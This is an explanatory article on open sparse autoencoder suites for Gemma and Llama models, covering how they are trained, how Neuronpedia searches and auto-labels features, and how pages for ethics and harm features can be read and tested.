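# Moral and harm features in open sparse autoencoder suites for Gemma and Llama

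## The open dictionaries and how they are built

Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama are families of large language models. Both companies publish the models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model continues a text, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy and record its internal activity. Since 2023, a popular tool for analysing these recordings has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, called its dictionary. Google, Fudan University, the company Goodfire and a number of individuals have put dictionaries for Gemma and Llama online. Some features in these dictionaries are active mostly on harmful or morally loaded text. Whether such a feature tracks a moral concept is a separate question that depends partly on how its builders trained the dictionary and on what text.

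Every Gemma or Llama model starts as a base model, which its developer trains to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text. If a user asks a base model a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers then train a copy further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The result is a chat model, which papers usually label "instruction-tuned" or "IT". Most of the open dictionaries are for base models, which have processed a lot of writing about wrongdoing but have not been trained to respond in any particular way when a user asks for help with a crime.

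### Why single neurons are hard to read

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. This list is called the residual stream, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a running record of everything the model has computed about the token so far. Each layer reads the stream and adds two updates to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a block called the MLP, which works on each token separately.

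The MLP contains thousands of units called neurons. A natural first step in interpreting a neuron is to collect the passages on which it is most active, but these passages often have nothing in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) treats this as a central obstacle for the field. For example, a neuron that is active on both courtroom testimony and bread recipes would be no use for detecting injustice, even if it contributes to the model's computation.

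The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. The overlap causes limited interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) list the assumptions behind this hypothesis: activity splits into independent features, each feature is a direction whose length gives the concept's strength, few features are active at a time, and there are more features than dimensions. They acknowledge published counterexamples, in which a concept does not correspond to a single direction, but still treat the hypothesis as a useful framework. If fairness were one of these exceptions, a dictionary would contain features that each capture part of it rather than a single feature for it.

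A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by finding the directions from data. Two 2023 papers, one by Bricken and colleagues and one by Cunningham and colleagues, showed that this works on language models, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the later edition of Anthropic's 2024 study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model.

### The equations and a small example

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

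$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity on one token, a vector of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $f(x)$, a vector of $M$ activation strengths, one per feature, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds the results and a constant to get $\hat{x}$. Google's papers call the learned unit a "latent" to distinguish it from the concept it may or may not represent. The distinction is sensible, but the word "feature" is now too common to avoid.

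Training pulls in two directions. The reconstruction should be close to the original, and few features should be active. Lieberum and colleagues minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0,$$

where the last term counts the active features (this count is the L0) and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. No human label enters the formula. Nobody tells the network what cruelty is, and a feature for cruelty appears only if giving cruelty a direction of its own lowers the total.

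The suites differ in the rule for $\sigma$. Early dictionaries used a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and added a penalty on the sum of the strengths. This penalty also shrank every strength below its proper value. Google uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$. If the encoder's raw score $z_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$, the score passes through unchanged, and otherwise the feature stays at zero. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

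Suppose the activity had only two numbers and the dictionary had three features, with decoder directions (1, 0) for theft, (0, 1) for money and (0.6, 0.8) for fraud. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions and all the constants are zero. On a token in a sentence about a pension scam, the activity is $x$ = (2.0, 2.5). The raw scores are 2.0 for theft, 2.5 for money and 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.2 for fraud. All are positive, since three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. A plain ReLU would leave every feature on, and the reconstruction would overshoot to (3.92, 5.06). With JumpReLU thresholds of 2.2, 2.6 and 1.0, only fraud stays on. The reconstruction is then 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56), and the squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01.

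Theft at 2.0 plus money at 2.5 also describes the same token, exactly but with two features. At $\lambda$ = 0.1, the fraud description has a loss of 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 and the pair has a loss of 0.20, so training favours a separate fraud feature. At $\lambda$ = 0.001, the losses are 0.011 and 0.002, so training favours the pair. A real run sums the loss over billions of tokens, but the same trade-off applies, so whether a dictionary has a feature for a particular wrong can depend on a value of $\lambda$ that its builders chose for other reasons.

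The two activation rules treat a faint token differently. At $x$ = (0.3, 0.4) the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. TopK with $K$ = 1 always keeps the highest score, so it keeps fraud at 0.5 even though the text may have nothing to do with fraud. JumpReLU keeps none of the features because all three scores are below its threshold. He and colleagues address the TopK problem by training with TopK and then replacing it with a fixed threshold that leaves $K$ features active on average. The choice of rule seems to matter little to human readers. When Google's researchers had people rate features from both kinds of dictionary, the ratings were about the same.

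*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much of the model's activity the released dictionaries fail to reconstruct on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It uses the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of 16,000 features with about 42 active per token leaves 24% unexplained. Doubling the number of active features lowers this to 21%, as does using a dictionary four times as wide with about 38 active. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, 37% is unexplained with 32,000 features and 32% with 128,000. Some of what a model computes about harm could be in the unexplained variance.

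*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes a feature by subtracting its contribution from the original activity, without replacing that activity with the reconstruction. This leaves the remainder, which the dictionary failed to capture, unchanged, so it doesn't spoil the test. In the example, subtracting the fraud feature's contribution from (2.0, 2.5) leaves (0.08, −0.06).

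### The published suites

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of dictionaries for studying the internals of its Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024 (Google DeepMind, 2024). It contains more than 400 dictionaries, or more than 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. The 400 have over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues put the training compute at over 20% of GPT-3's, which explains why few groups outside large companies attempt this. The dictionaries cover every layer of the 2B and 9B base models at three sites (the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output), and three layers of the 27B base model. They were trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text, which is mostly English, and they did worst on a multilingual collection of European parliamentary proceedings.

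The suite includes few dictionaries for chat models. Google trained them only for the 9B model, on the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 of its 42. Instead of conversations, Lieberum and colleagues used the same pretraining documents, formatting each one as a user's message. The chat model therefore processed ordinary web text in place of a request and hardly ever produced an answer, so a feature specific to declining a harmful request would have had little chance to form.

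A feature number in this suite identifies a feature only when given with the model, site, layer, width and sparsity. The Neuronpedia demo that Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page links to, for instance, uses layer 20 of the 2B model with 16,000 features and an average of 71 active. A general feature in a narrow dictionary tends to break up into several specialised ones in a wider dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. Someone looking for "harm" might find a single feature at a width of 16,000, but only separate features for poisoning, assault and threats at a million. Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries of several widths on the same layers so that others could study this, and they leave open whether splitting helps or hurts in practice.

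Llama Scope followed in October 2024, from a group mostly at Fudan University. It contains 256 dictionaries trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, covering 32 layers, four positions in each layer, and two widths. Three of the positions are the ones Google used, and the fourth is for a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the input of an MLP block and predicts its output. The training text is SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer pages. Anyone can check what kinds of moral language it contains, which is an advantage over Gemma Scope. Llama Scope has no chat version. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has also published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, which it says were trained on about 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama v2, another public web collection.

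Gemma Scope 2, released on 19 December 2025, filled most of the gap in dictionaries for chat models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes, from 270M to 27B, and every dictionary for a base model has a chat counterpart. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues made the counterparts by continuing to train the base dictionaries on conversations. The user prompts came from two public collections, OASST1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models wrote the replies. The chat features can therefore reflect what the model does when it answers, including when it refuses. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters.

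Two changes in training affect which moral features the newer suite can contain. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training, in which nested dictionaries of increasing size must each reconstruct the model's activations without the larger ones. The small inner dictionaries have to learn general concepts, so a broad feature is more likely to remain alongside its more specialised versions. They also penalised features that are active too often, and found that they could eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty is reasonable, since frequent features had been slightly less interpretable in their automated tests. But if the model has a very general sense of good and bad that is present on a large share of text, no single feature in this suite could represent it.

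For most purposes, the model card of Google's *Gemma Scope 2* recommends using four layers per model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth, which offer the most widths. It also recommends medium sparsity and 64,000 or 256,000 features. Neuronpedia's demo of the suite lets visitors browse safety-relevant features of the 27B chat model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) lists permissive licences for both Google suites (Creative Commons Attribution) and Llama Scope (Apache 2.0).

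Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the main source of open dictionaries for Llama chat models. It had already built a dictionary for the older Llama 3 8B, and after trying various combinations of data, the team settled on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains about a million real conversations with chatbots (McGrath, 2024, *Understanding and steering Llama 3*). Its two open dictionaries use the same data. According to Goodfire's announcement, one covers layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 91 features active on an average token, and the other covers layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with 121. Goodfire covers far fewer layers per model than the other suites, but its dictionaries were trained on chat models processing conversations.

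| Suite | Source | Model | Layers | Features per dictionary | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, base | all | 16K and 65K (2B), 16K and 131K (9B), up to 1M on a few layers | text like Gemma 1's pretraining data |
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, base | 10, 22, 34 | 131K | same |
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, chat | 9, 20, 31 | 16K, 131K | same, inside the chat format |
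| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base | all 32 | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base | all | 16K and 256K, up to 1M on four layers | text like Gemma 3's pretraining data |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, chat | all | same | then OASST1 and LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts with Gemma's replies |
| Goodfire | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 19 | – | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
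| Goodfire | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B, chat | 50 | – | LMSYS-Chat-1M |

### The features that Goodfire removed

On the model cards for its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and the one for the 70B model, Goodfire states that it removed toxic features before release and offers safety researchers access to them on request. In a separate post, it says it removed about 30% of the features in the 8B dictionary and about 3.5% in the 70B one. Those figures include dead features, which are never active, so the toxic share of the 8B dictionary is below 30% by an unknown amount. The gap between the two percentages does not measure a difference in how much harmful content the two models represent. According to Goodfire, most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content and came from the conversations in the training data.

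The removal was incomplete. Neuronpedia, the public site for browsing features, still shows a feature in the 70B dictionary with the automated label "provide harmful output" and another with the label "offensive language and content". Goodfire has not published a list of the features it removed.

This filtering limits what a search of Goodfire's dictionaries can establish. If a search of the 8B dictionary finds no torture feature, the model may lack one, the training may have missed it, or Goodfire may have deleted it, and an outside researcher cannot tell which. Counts of harm features will also be too low. Comparisons with Llama Scope to see how chat training changed Llama's moral features have the same problem, because a feature present in the base dictionary but missing from the chat one may have been filtered out. Finding a feature is still good evidence, since deletion cannot create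 one. The Gemma suites are safer for negative findings, because Lieberum and colleagues describe no such filtering and the chat dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2 drew on prompts from the same LMSYS collection that gave Goodfire its graphic features.

### Dictionaries for newer models

Google has since released Gemma 4, but in August 2026 its developer page for *Gemma Scope* still presented Gemma Scope 2, which was built for Gemma 3, as the current suite. (Alibaba's Qwen models got their own suite, Qwen-Scope, in April 2026.) Individuals and small groups have released some dictionaries for Gemma 4. *Gemma 4 SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) is the most visible of these releases. It put Matryoshka dictionaries for several Gemma 4 base models on Neuronpedia in June 2026. The one for the 31B model has 131,000 features at layer 30.

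Dictionaries for the chat models are scarcer. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, the Hugging Face user atawfeek started with three base dictionaries from that family. They failed badly on the chat model's activity, so atawfeek repaired them by training on another 25 million tokens, half web text and half conversations. The more ambitious *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers every layer of the small E2B chat model with 49,152 features each, though its maker has been publishing the layers one at a time as they finish. Shaw (2026), in *gemma-loupe*, also provides dictionaries for the E2B text layers, trained on English web pages.

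Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* covers all 60 layers of the 31B model, with 43,008 features per layer. Only 50 features in each layer come with labels, which makes 3,000 out of about 2.6 million. Anyone looking for moral concepts among the rest would first have to label them.

No Llama suite on the scale of Llama Scope appears to have come out in 2026, and Goodfire last updated its 70B dictionary in January 2025. Research on moral features in Llama still relies on dictionaries for a 2024 base model and filtered dictionaries for two layers of chat models.

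## How people search for and label moral features on Neuronpedia

Anyone who wants to find a moral feature in the open dictionaries will probably start on Neuronpedia, which gives each feature it hosts a public page. Johnny Lin launched the site in 2023 as a game in which players read passages that activated a neuron, explained what the passages had in common, and checked other players' explanations. In the 2024 post *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the team said it was moving from crowdsourcing to hosting sparse autoencoders for researchers. The site already had more than 600,000 feature pages, and language models were now writing the explanations. The team admitted in the post that these explanations were "not currently amazing".

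The site now hosts both Gemma Scope suites, Llama Scope and Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. Neuronpedia reports 50 million searchable features and other directions. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) count more than 64 million for the Gemma 3 models alone, including transcoder features, in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, so the 50 million figure is either old or narrowly defined. On either count, people can have read only a tiny fraction of the pages, so what a visitor finds depends heavily on the search tools.

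### Searching the labels

The simplest tool searches the labels, the short descriptions at the top of each feature page. It ranks them by how close they are in meaning to the query, so a search for "cruelty" could return a feature labelled "abuse of animals" even though they share no words. A visitor can search the whole site or only one release, model or dictionary. The page for the Llama Scope suite of He and colleagues offers all these options. The visitor then opens the most promising results and reads the passages on which each feature is most active.

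*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, offers a visual alternative for one dictionary. It lays out 16,384 Gemma Scope features on a searchable map and groups them into clusters, each with a description written by a language model. The map also shows how much the dictionary contains besides moral features. Many features concern programming, which the researchers attribute to the training text.

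A label search on Neuronpedia cannot find an unlabelled feature, even one about betrayal or torture. For example, in the layer 53 dictionary for the Gemma 3 27B chat model, feature 239978 has a page but no label, and feature 240327 was still unlabelled in mid-2026. Chanin and colleagues had expected to finish labelling this suite by 14 February.

The labels also differ in when and how they were generated. In November 2025, Neuronpedia regenerated many of its Gemma Scope labels with a newer procedure, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. For Gemma 2 9B, it regenerated labels only for the even-numbered layers from 24 to 32. A search across the whole model therefore returns labels from different procedures, so a difference between two layers may come from the labelling rather than the model.

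A search for "injustice" that returns nothing is weak evidence that the model lacks a feature for it. Any results also need checking, since a feature labelled "ethics" might be active only on the names of university courses.

### Running a sentence through the model

The other main tool finds features by running a passage the visitor types through the model and the dictionary, instead of by searching labels. The results list the features that were active on the passage. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, by default the site ranks features by their highest strength on any single token. The visitor can click on particular tokens to rank features by their total strength on only those tokens, or tick boxes to show only certain layers.

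Suppose a visitor enters "She cheated her sister", and a feature for female pronouns reaches a strength of 40 on "She" while a feature for dishonesty reaches 12 on "cheated". The pronoun feature ranks higher by default, but the dishonesty feature moves ahead if the visitor selects "cheated" and searches again, provided the pronoun feature is inactive on that word. With a longer passage and thousands of features, a visitor who never selects a token may not scroll far enough to see the dishonesty feature.

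When a search covers several layers at once, the combined ranking will tend to favour the layers with the largest activity. McDougall and colleagues note that the size of the model's activity can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They even this out during training and then rescale the finished dictionaries to fit the original activity, so a strength of 40 in one layer is not comparable with 40 in another. Searching one layer at a time avoids this problem.

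*New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a variant that shows the top features for every token in the passage, though only for one dictionary at a time. By default, it sorts features by the number of tokens on which they are active. In Lin's demonstration, searching a text about the Magna Carta returned a feature for "historical references" that was active on 14 tokens. Sorting this way suits topics better than moral judgements, because a passage may mention money in every line but contain only one word, such as "swindled", that marks what happened as wrong.

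The variant also has a slider that hides features with a high activation density, meaning those active on a large share of text. This removes a lot of noise, but it can also hide features for general concepts. When Lin wanted a feature for words beginning with "z", he had to relax the slider, because he expected it to be active far more often than a specific feature like "zebra". The feature he found was active on all 427 Scrabble words beginning with "z" that he tested. By the same reasoning, someone looking for a broad wrongdoing feature should relax the slider, even though this will let in features for punctuation and common grammar.

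This kind of search finds only features that are active on the visitor's passage, so a feature for unfair division won't appear if the only example is about a burglary. The results also include features for the passage's non-moral content. A story about a pension scam, for example, will bring up features for old age, banks and telephones. To help separate out the moral features, the visitor could run a matched pair of passages, such as "The manager gave both workers their bonus" and "The manager kept both workers' bonus", and look for features that are active on only one of them. One pair is not enough, because the difference might come from the word "kept".

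Some models lack this tool altogether. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-1B* page, for example, has offered the label search alone, with a button for requesting the other.

### How the site makes a label

To label features, Neuronpedia runs a dictionary over a large sample of text and records where each feature is active. It then gives a language model some of the passages where a feature is most active and prompts it for a short description. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* lists GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as the original labelling models. Later labels come from cheaper or newer models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

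The size of the sample matters for rare features. The sample for Gemma 2 27B has 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. The sample for the Gemma 3 27B chat model has 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or about 122 million tokens, drawn from the same two collections of conversations that McDougall and colleagues used in training. A feature that is active on one token in a million would have about three examples in the smaller sample and about 120 in the larger one. If a feature for a rare topic, such as torture, has only three examples, the labelling model may base the label on a detail they share by chance.

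Neuronpedia has used several labelling procedures, which give the labelling model different inputs. The older standard one comes from OpenAI's work on explaining neurons, and Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page credits Lin with adapting it to newer models. According to EleutherAI, this procedure gives the labelling model each passage as a list, with one token and its activation strength per line. EleutherAI's own version keeps the passage as running text and puts marks around the most strongly activated tokens, which is closer to how a person would read it.

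The older procedure leaves out what the feature does to the model's output. Each feature has a set of promoted words, the words whose probability rises most when its decoder direction is added to the residual stream. In an example from Lin (2025), *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the older procedure described a feature as a mixture of places, political words and code. Its promoted words were all cities, and a new procedure that used them labelled it "cities". Some features are about the next token instead of the current one. The older procedure had labelled one such feature "citation numbers", but Lin found that it was always active just before the number 8. Lin acknowledges that labels often fail, and that the new procedure may be worse at noticing subtle patterns across longer passages. This matters for moral features because whether an act is wrong often depends on something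 several sentences earlier.

The labels from the 2025 update come from a related procedure. According to Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page, the labelling model receives 24 tokens around each activation peak, the token at the peak and the top ten promoted words. It gets few instructions, on the theory that a capable model needs little guidance. For one feature in a layer 5 transcoder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote hundreds of words of deliberation, including the rule that its answer should be 3 to 20 words long, and stopped before reaching an answer. The site stored all of this text as the label. Other labels from the same batch include "M", "through" and "hound". The batch comes from a narrow range of one early-layer dictionary, so it is a poor guide to the site as a whole, but a search for moral terms would miss these features even if they represented moral concepts.

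A visitor who doubts a label can request another. On the page for a Gemma 3 feature labelled "phishing emails and websites", for example, a form lets the visitor choose a labelling procedure and a model. The visitor must supply an API key for the model's provider. The model generates the new label, so it is still an automated label. It appears beside the old one, with the procedure, the model and the requester's username.

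### Three labels for one feature

A feature's label can depend heavily on the labelling model and procedure. Neuronpedia lists three labels for feature 71496 in the layer 22 dictionary of the Gemma 2 27B base model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using the newer procedure, labelled it "ethical conduct and welfare". A user called jyhe0408 then requested two more labels with the older procedure. OpenAI's o4-mini gave "nouns naming systemic injustices or social-ethical issues", with colonialism, sexism, racism and violence toward animals as examples. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "phrases expressing moral or ethical concerns about harm, waste, or mistreatment".

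All three labels tie the feature to moral language and would cover a sentence condemning the abuse of farm animals, but they differ in nearly every other way. Gemini's label is about good conduct, while the other two are about things that are wrong. The o4-mini label covers individual nouns and large social problems, whereas Claude's covers whole phrases and would include a complaint about wasted food.

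Gemini's label may differ from the other two partly because Gemini had different evidence. The words the feature promotes most are "ethical" and "ethics", followed closely by "charity" and "humanitarian". Gemini was given these words, whereas the older procedure provides only the text on which the feature is active. Gemini's label may therefore describe the feature's effect on the output while the other two describe what activates it, so all three could be partly right. For example, the feature might be active on "sexism" and make the word "ethical" more likely soon afterwards. The promoted words aren't independent evidence for Gemini's label, though, because Gemini used them to write it.

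The o4-mini and Claude labels come from the same procedure applied to the same feature, so they probably differ because of the labelling model. To someone searching for "colonialism", the feature would look relevant with the o4-mini label but not with Claude's.

Visitors can test a feature on text of their own, and the team recommended this in *Announcing Neuronpedia* because the strongest examples can be misleading. For feature 71496, a useful test would consist of sentences for which the labels make different predictions:

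| Test sentence | Gemini: ethical conduct and welfare | o4-mini: nouns for systemic injustice | Claude: concern over harm, waste or mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ethics board approved the charity's welfare budget. | active | inactive | inactive |
| Chapter 4 covers colonialism and chapter 5 covers sexism. | inactive | active on the two nouns | inactive |
| It is a disgrace that the shop throws away good bread. | unclear | inactive | active |

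Twenty sentences of each kind would be better than one, because a single sentence might contain another word that activates the feature. The activation on each token also helps test the labels, since it should peak on the nouns if the o4-mini label is right and on phrases of disapproval if Claude's is right.

None of the labels settles whether the feature responds to wrongdoing or only to moral language. A fourth kind of sentence could test this by describing a wrong without any moral vocabulary, such as "He emptied his brother's savings account and blamed the bank." If the feature is active on many sentences like this, it may represent wrongdoing itself, and all three labels are too narrow. If it is active only when someone uses moral language, it is a feature for that way of talking. The second possibility seems more likely given the promoted words, but only a test could establish it.

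Any check should also cover the feature's weaker activations. Its activation density is 0.052%. If that figure comes from the page's own sample, the feature was active on about 1,600 tokens, and the labels were based on only the strongest few. Someone could read 50 passages each from the top, middle and bottom of the activation range. If the feature is about injustice at the top but office policy at the bottom, it would be a poor detector of injustice at a low threshold.

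### How much of the labelling is human

Visitors can vote for a label, write a new one, comment on a feature or add it to a public list. Neuronpedia may credit votes and explanations to the contributor's username, so a reader can sometimes tell whether several contributions come from the same person.

The pages of four moral and harm features show little sign that people label or discuss them. The four are feature 71496 and the phishing feature, plus a Gemma 3 feature labeled "safety and harm" and a Gemma 2 9B feature for scams and online fraud. Language models wrote all six of their labels. Users requested only two of these, and both requests came from jyhe0408, who asked two models to label feature 71496. The scam feature's only label carries the username "bot" on Neuronpedia. Feature 71496 and the "safety and harm" feature are in no lists and have no comments.

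The four pages weren't chosen at random, so we can't use them to estimate a rate for the whole site. Still, the pattern doesn't look specific to moral features. Of three Llama Scope features on neutral subjects, such as document summaries, one has a user-requested label, which Neuronpedia credits to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the user lu-christina. The other two have only the bot's label, and Neuronpedia shows no lists or comments for either.

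A November 2026 headline on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, gives a much larger number, 1.3 million community explanations. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction* to the platform, these explanations came from community researchers and describe neurons in MLP blocks. Because they describe neurons rather than dictionary features, they add nothing to the labels of moral features in Gemma Scope or Llama Scope.

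Researchers tend to publish their findings in papers rather than in Neuronpedia comments, so a feature with no comments may still have been studied. But readers should treat the label "safety and harm" on the site as one model's guess, because it has no votes, objections or second readings behind it.

### The safety demo for Gemma 3

Because so few people have annotated individual features, a selection made by the dictionary's builders could be a useful shortcut. Google's first demo on the site, Neuronpedia's *Exploring Gemma Scope* (2024), introduces beginners to the features of Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma Scope 2 demo, by McDougall and colleagues, focuses more narrowly on safety. It has one part for browsing features, one for tracing how features influence each other during a response, and one for searching and testing.

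Google chose fraud as its example of a harm. The launch post by McDougall and colleagues shows a feature that "seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails", in an example of how the model recognises a suspicious message. Chanin and colleagues illustrate their account of the demo with a feature about AI. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds four examples by number: feature 23266 at layer 31, and features 2878, 50705 and 57326 at layer 53. The post attributes them to the 27B chat model in one place and the 270M chat model in another. Only the 27B model has a layer 53, so that is the model to search, in the dictionaries with 262,000 features and medium sparsity.

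These announcements describe no feature for fairness, cruelty or moral wrongdoing in general. They focus on security problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), and the way a model refuses requests. Fraudulent email is also an easy case because it has a recognisable style, with urgent warnings, links and requests for account details. A feature could identify it without representing anything about deceit. A fair test of whether the feature represents deceit would include honest bank emails with much of the same vocabulary and an in-person swindle with almost none of it.

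## Moral and harm concepts found on published feature pages

The open dictionaries contain features labelled as ethics, cruelty and fairness, though Google's announcements describe no features for these concepts. For most of these features, the public evidence is a single web page each. The pages share a layout, so one example shows how to read them.

### How to read a feature page

Feature 4119 is in the layer 11 dictionary for the Gemma 2 2B base model. GPT-4o mini labeled it "concepts related to ethics and moral considerations". Neuronpedia puts its activation density at 0.221%, measured on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each. The feature was therefore active on about 10,400 of roughly 4.7 million tokens, and the 20 strongest passages show very little of what activates it.

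A feature's density also depends on the text used to measure it. An ethics feature, for example, would have a lower density on code than on sermons. For Gemma 2, Neuronpedia used the Pile, a public collection that includes academic papers, web pages and code. It used the Pile for the Gemma 2 chat model too, so the densities on those pages were measured on documents rather than conversations.

The page then lists ten promoted words, each with a score. For feature 4119, the top two are "moral" at 1.25 and "ethics" at 1.19. The scores come from the output matrix, which the model uses at the end of its computation to turn the residual stream into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. If $d$ is the feature's decoder direction and $W_U$ is the output matrix, with one column per token, the scores are

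$$s = W_U^{\top} d.$$

Suppose a fraud feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 1) for "scam", (1.5, 0) for "burglar" and (0.5, −0.5) for "bread". The scores are 1.4, 0.9 and −0.1, so "scam" ranks first. When the feature is active, its strength multiplies every score. At a strength of 2, feature 4119 would add 2.5 to the logit of "moral", which would multiply the odds of "moral" relative to a word with a score of zero by about 12. The true factor will differ because the model rescales the stream just before this step.

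All ten entries for feature 4119 are forms of five words: "moral", "morals", "morality", "ethics" and "ethical". The page also lists words that the feature makes less likely, which are harder to interpret. They include "miraculous", "prophecy" and "foretold", which might suggest a contrast between ethics and religious stories, but also "stroke" and the programming term "XtraEditors". The same odd tokens recur on Gemma pages whatever the topic. For example, features for cruelty, guilt and racism all suppress "propOrder", so it is probably noise.

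### What the promoted words leave out

The promoted words show only part of a feature's effect on the output. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, separate a direct effect, which travels through the residual stream to the output unchanged, from indirect effects, which arise when later layers read the feature and respond to it. For a feature with strength $a$ in layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, the total effect of a small change on the logits $y$ is

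$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = W_U^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}(I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k)\right] d.$$

Here $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ describe how the attention and MLP blocks of layer $k$ respond to a small change in the stream, and $I$ is the part that passes through unchanged. Setting every $J$ to zero leaves $W_U^{\top} d$, which is the list on the feature page. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the list for feature 4119 omits the effect of 14 later layers on the feature.

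The list also comes entirely from the decoder, while the encoder determines when the feature is active. Lee and colleagues scored the standard word list on how well it identified the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs the feature promotes. It averaged 1.0% on inputs and 7.8% on outputs across the layers of Gemma 3 1B. The presence of "torture" in the list therefore does not show that the feature is active on that word.

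The example passages fill this gap, as on Neuronpedia's page for a theft feature in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The feature reaches its highest strength, 31.45, on the noun "theft". It reaches between 10 and 18 on "robbery", 13 on "burglary" and 6.8 on "extortion". On the verb "stealing" it reaches only 4.43, barely above the 3.23 for the token "Crime" in "Crimea". The top passages are mostly police statistics and court reports. The feature therefore responds mainly to the noun "theft" in crime reporting, and would largely miss a first-person confession to stealing.

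Its promoted words are different again, and include "spree", "prevention", "motive" and "detection", which might follow "theft" in a news story. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers terms for this difference. Input features capture patterns in the text that the model reads, and output features mainly influence the tokens it generates. One feature can do some of both.

### A catalogue of pages

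The table lists Gemma Scope and Llama Scope features whose promoted words are somewhat related to their labels. GPT-4o mini generated all the labels except the Gemma 3 one, which came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. "Wide" marks dictionaries with 131,000 or more features. The other dictionaries have 16,000 features for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama.

| Concept | Model and layer | Feature | Automated label | Promoted words | Density |
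|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Gemma 2 2B, 2 | 6410 | discussions or references to moral values and ethical considerations | moral 0.84, TagMode 0.76 | 0.054% |
| Ethics | Gemma 2 2B, 11 | 4119 | concepts related to ethics and moral considerations | moral 1.25, ethics 1.19 | 0.221% |
| Ethics | Gemma 2 9B, 33 | 264 | discussions concerning moral and ethical beliefs and their implications | moral 2.27, ethical 2.22 | 0.594% |
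| Wrongdoing | Gemma 2 2B, 1 | 5644 | the concept of wrongdoing and related judgments | wrong 2.45, errado 1.19 | 0.076% |
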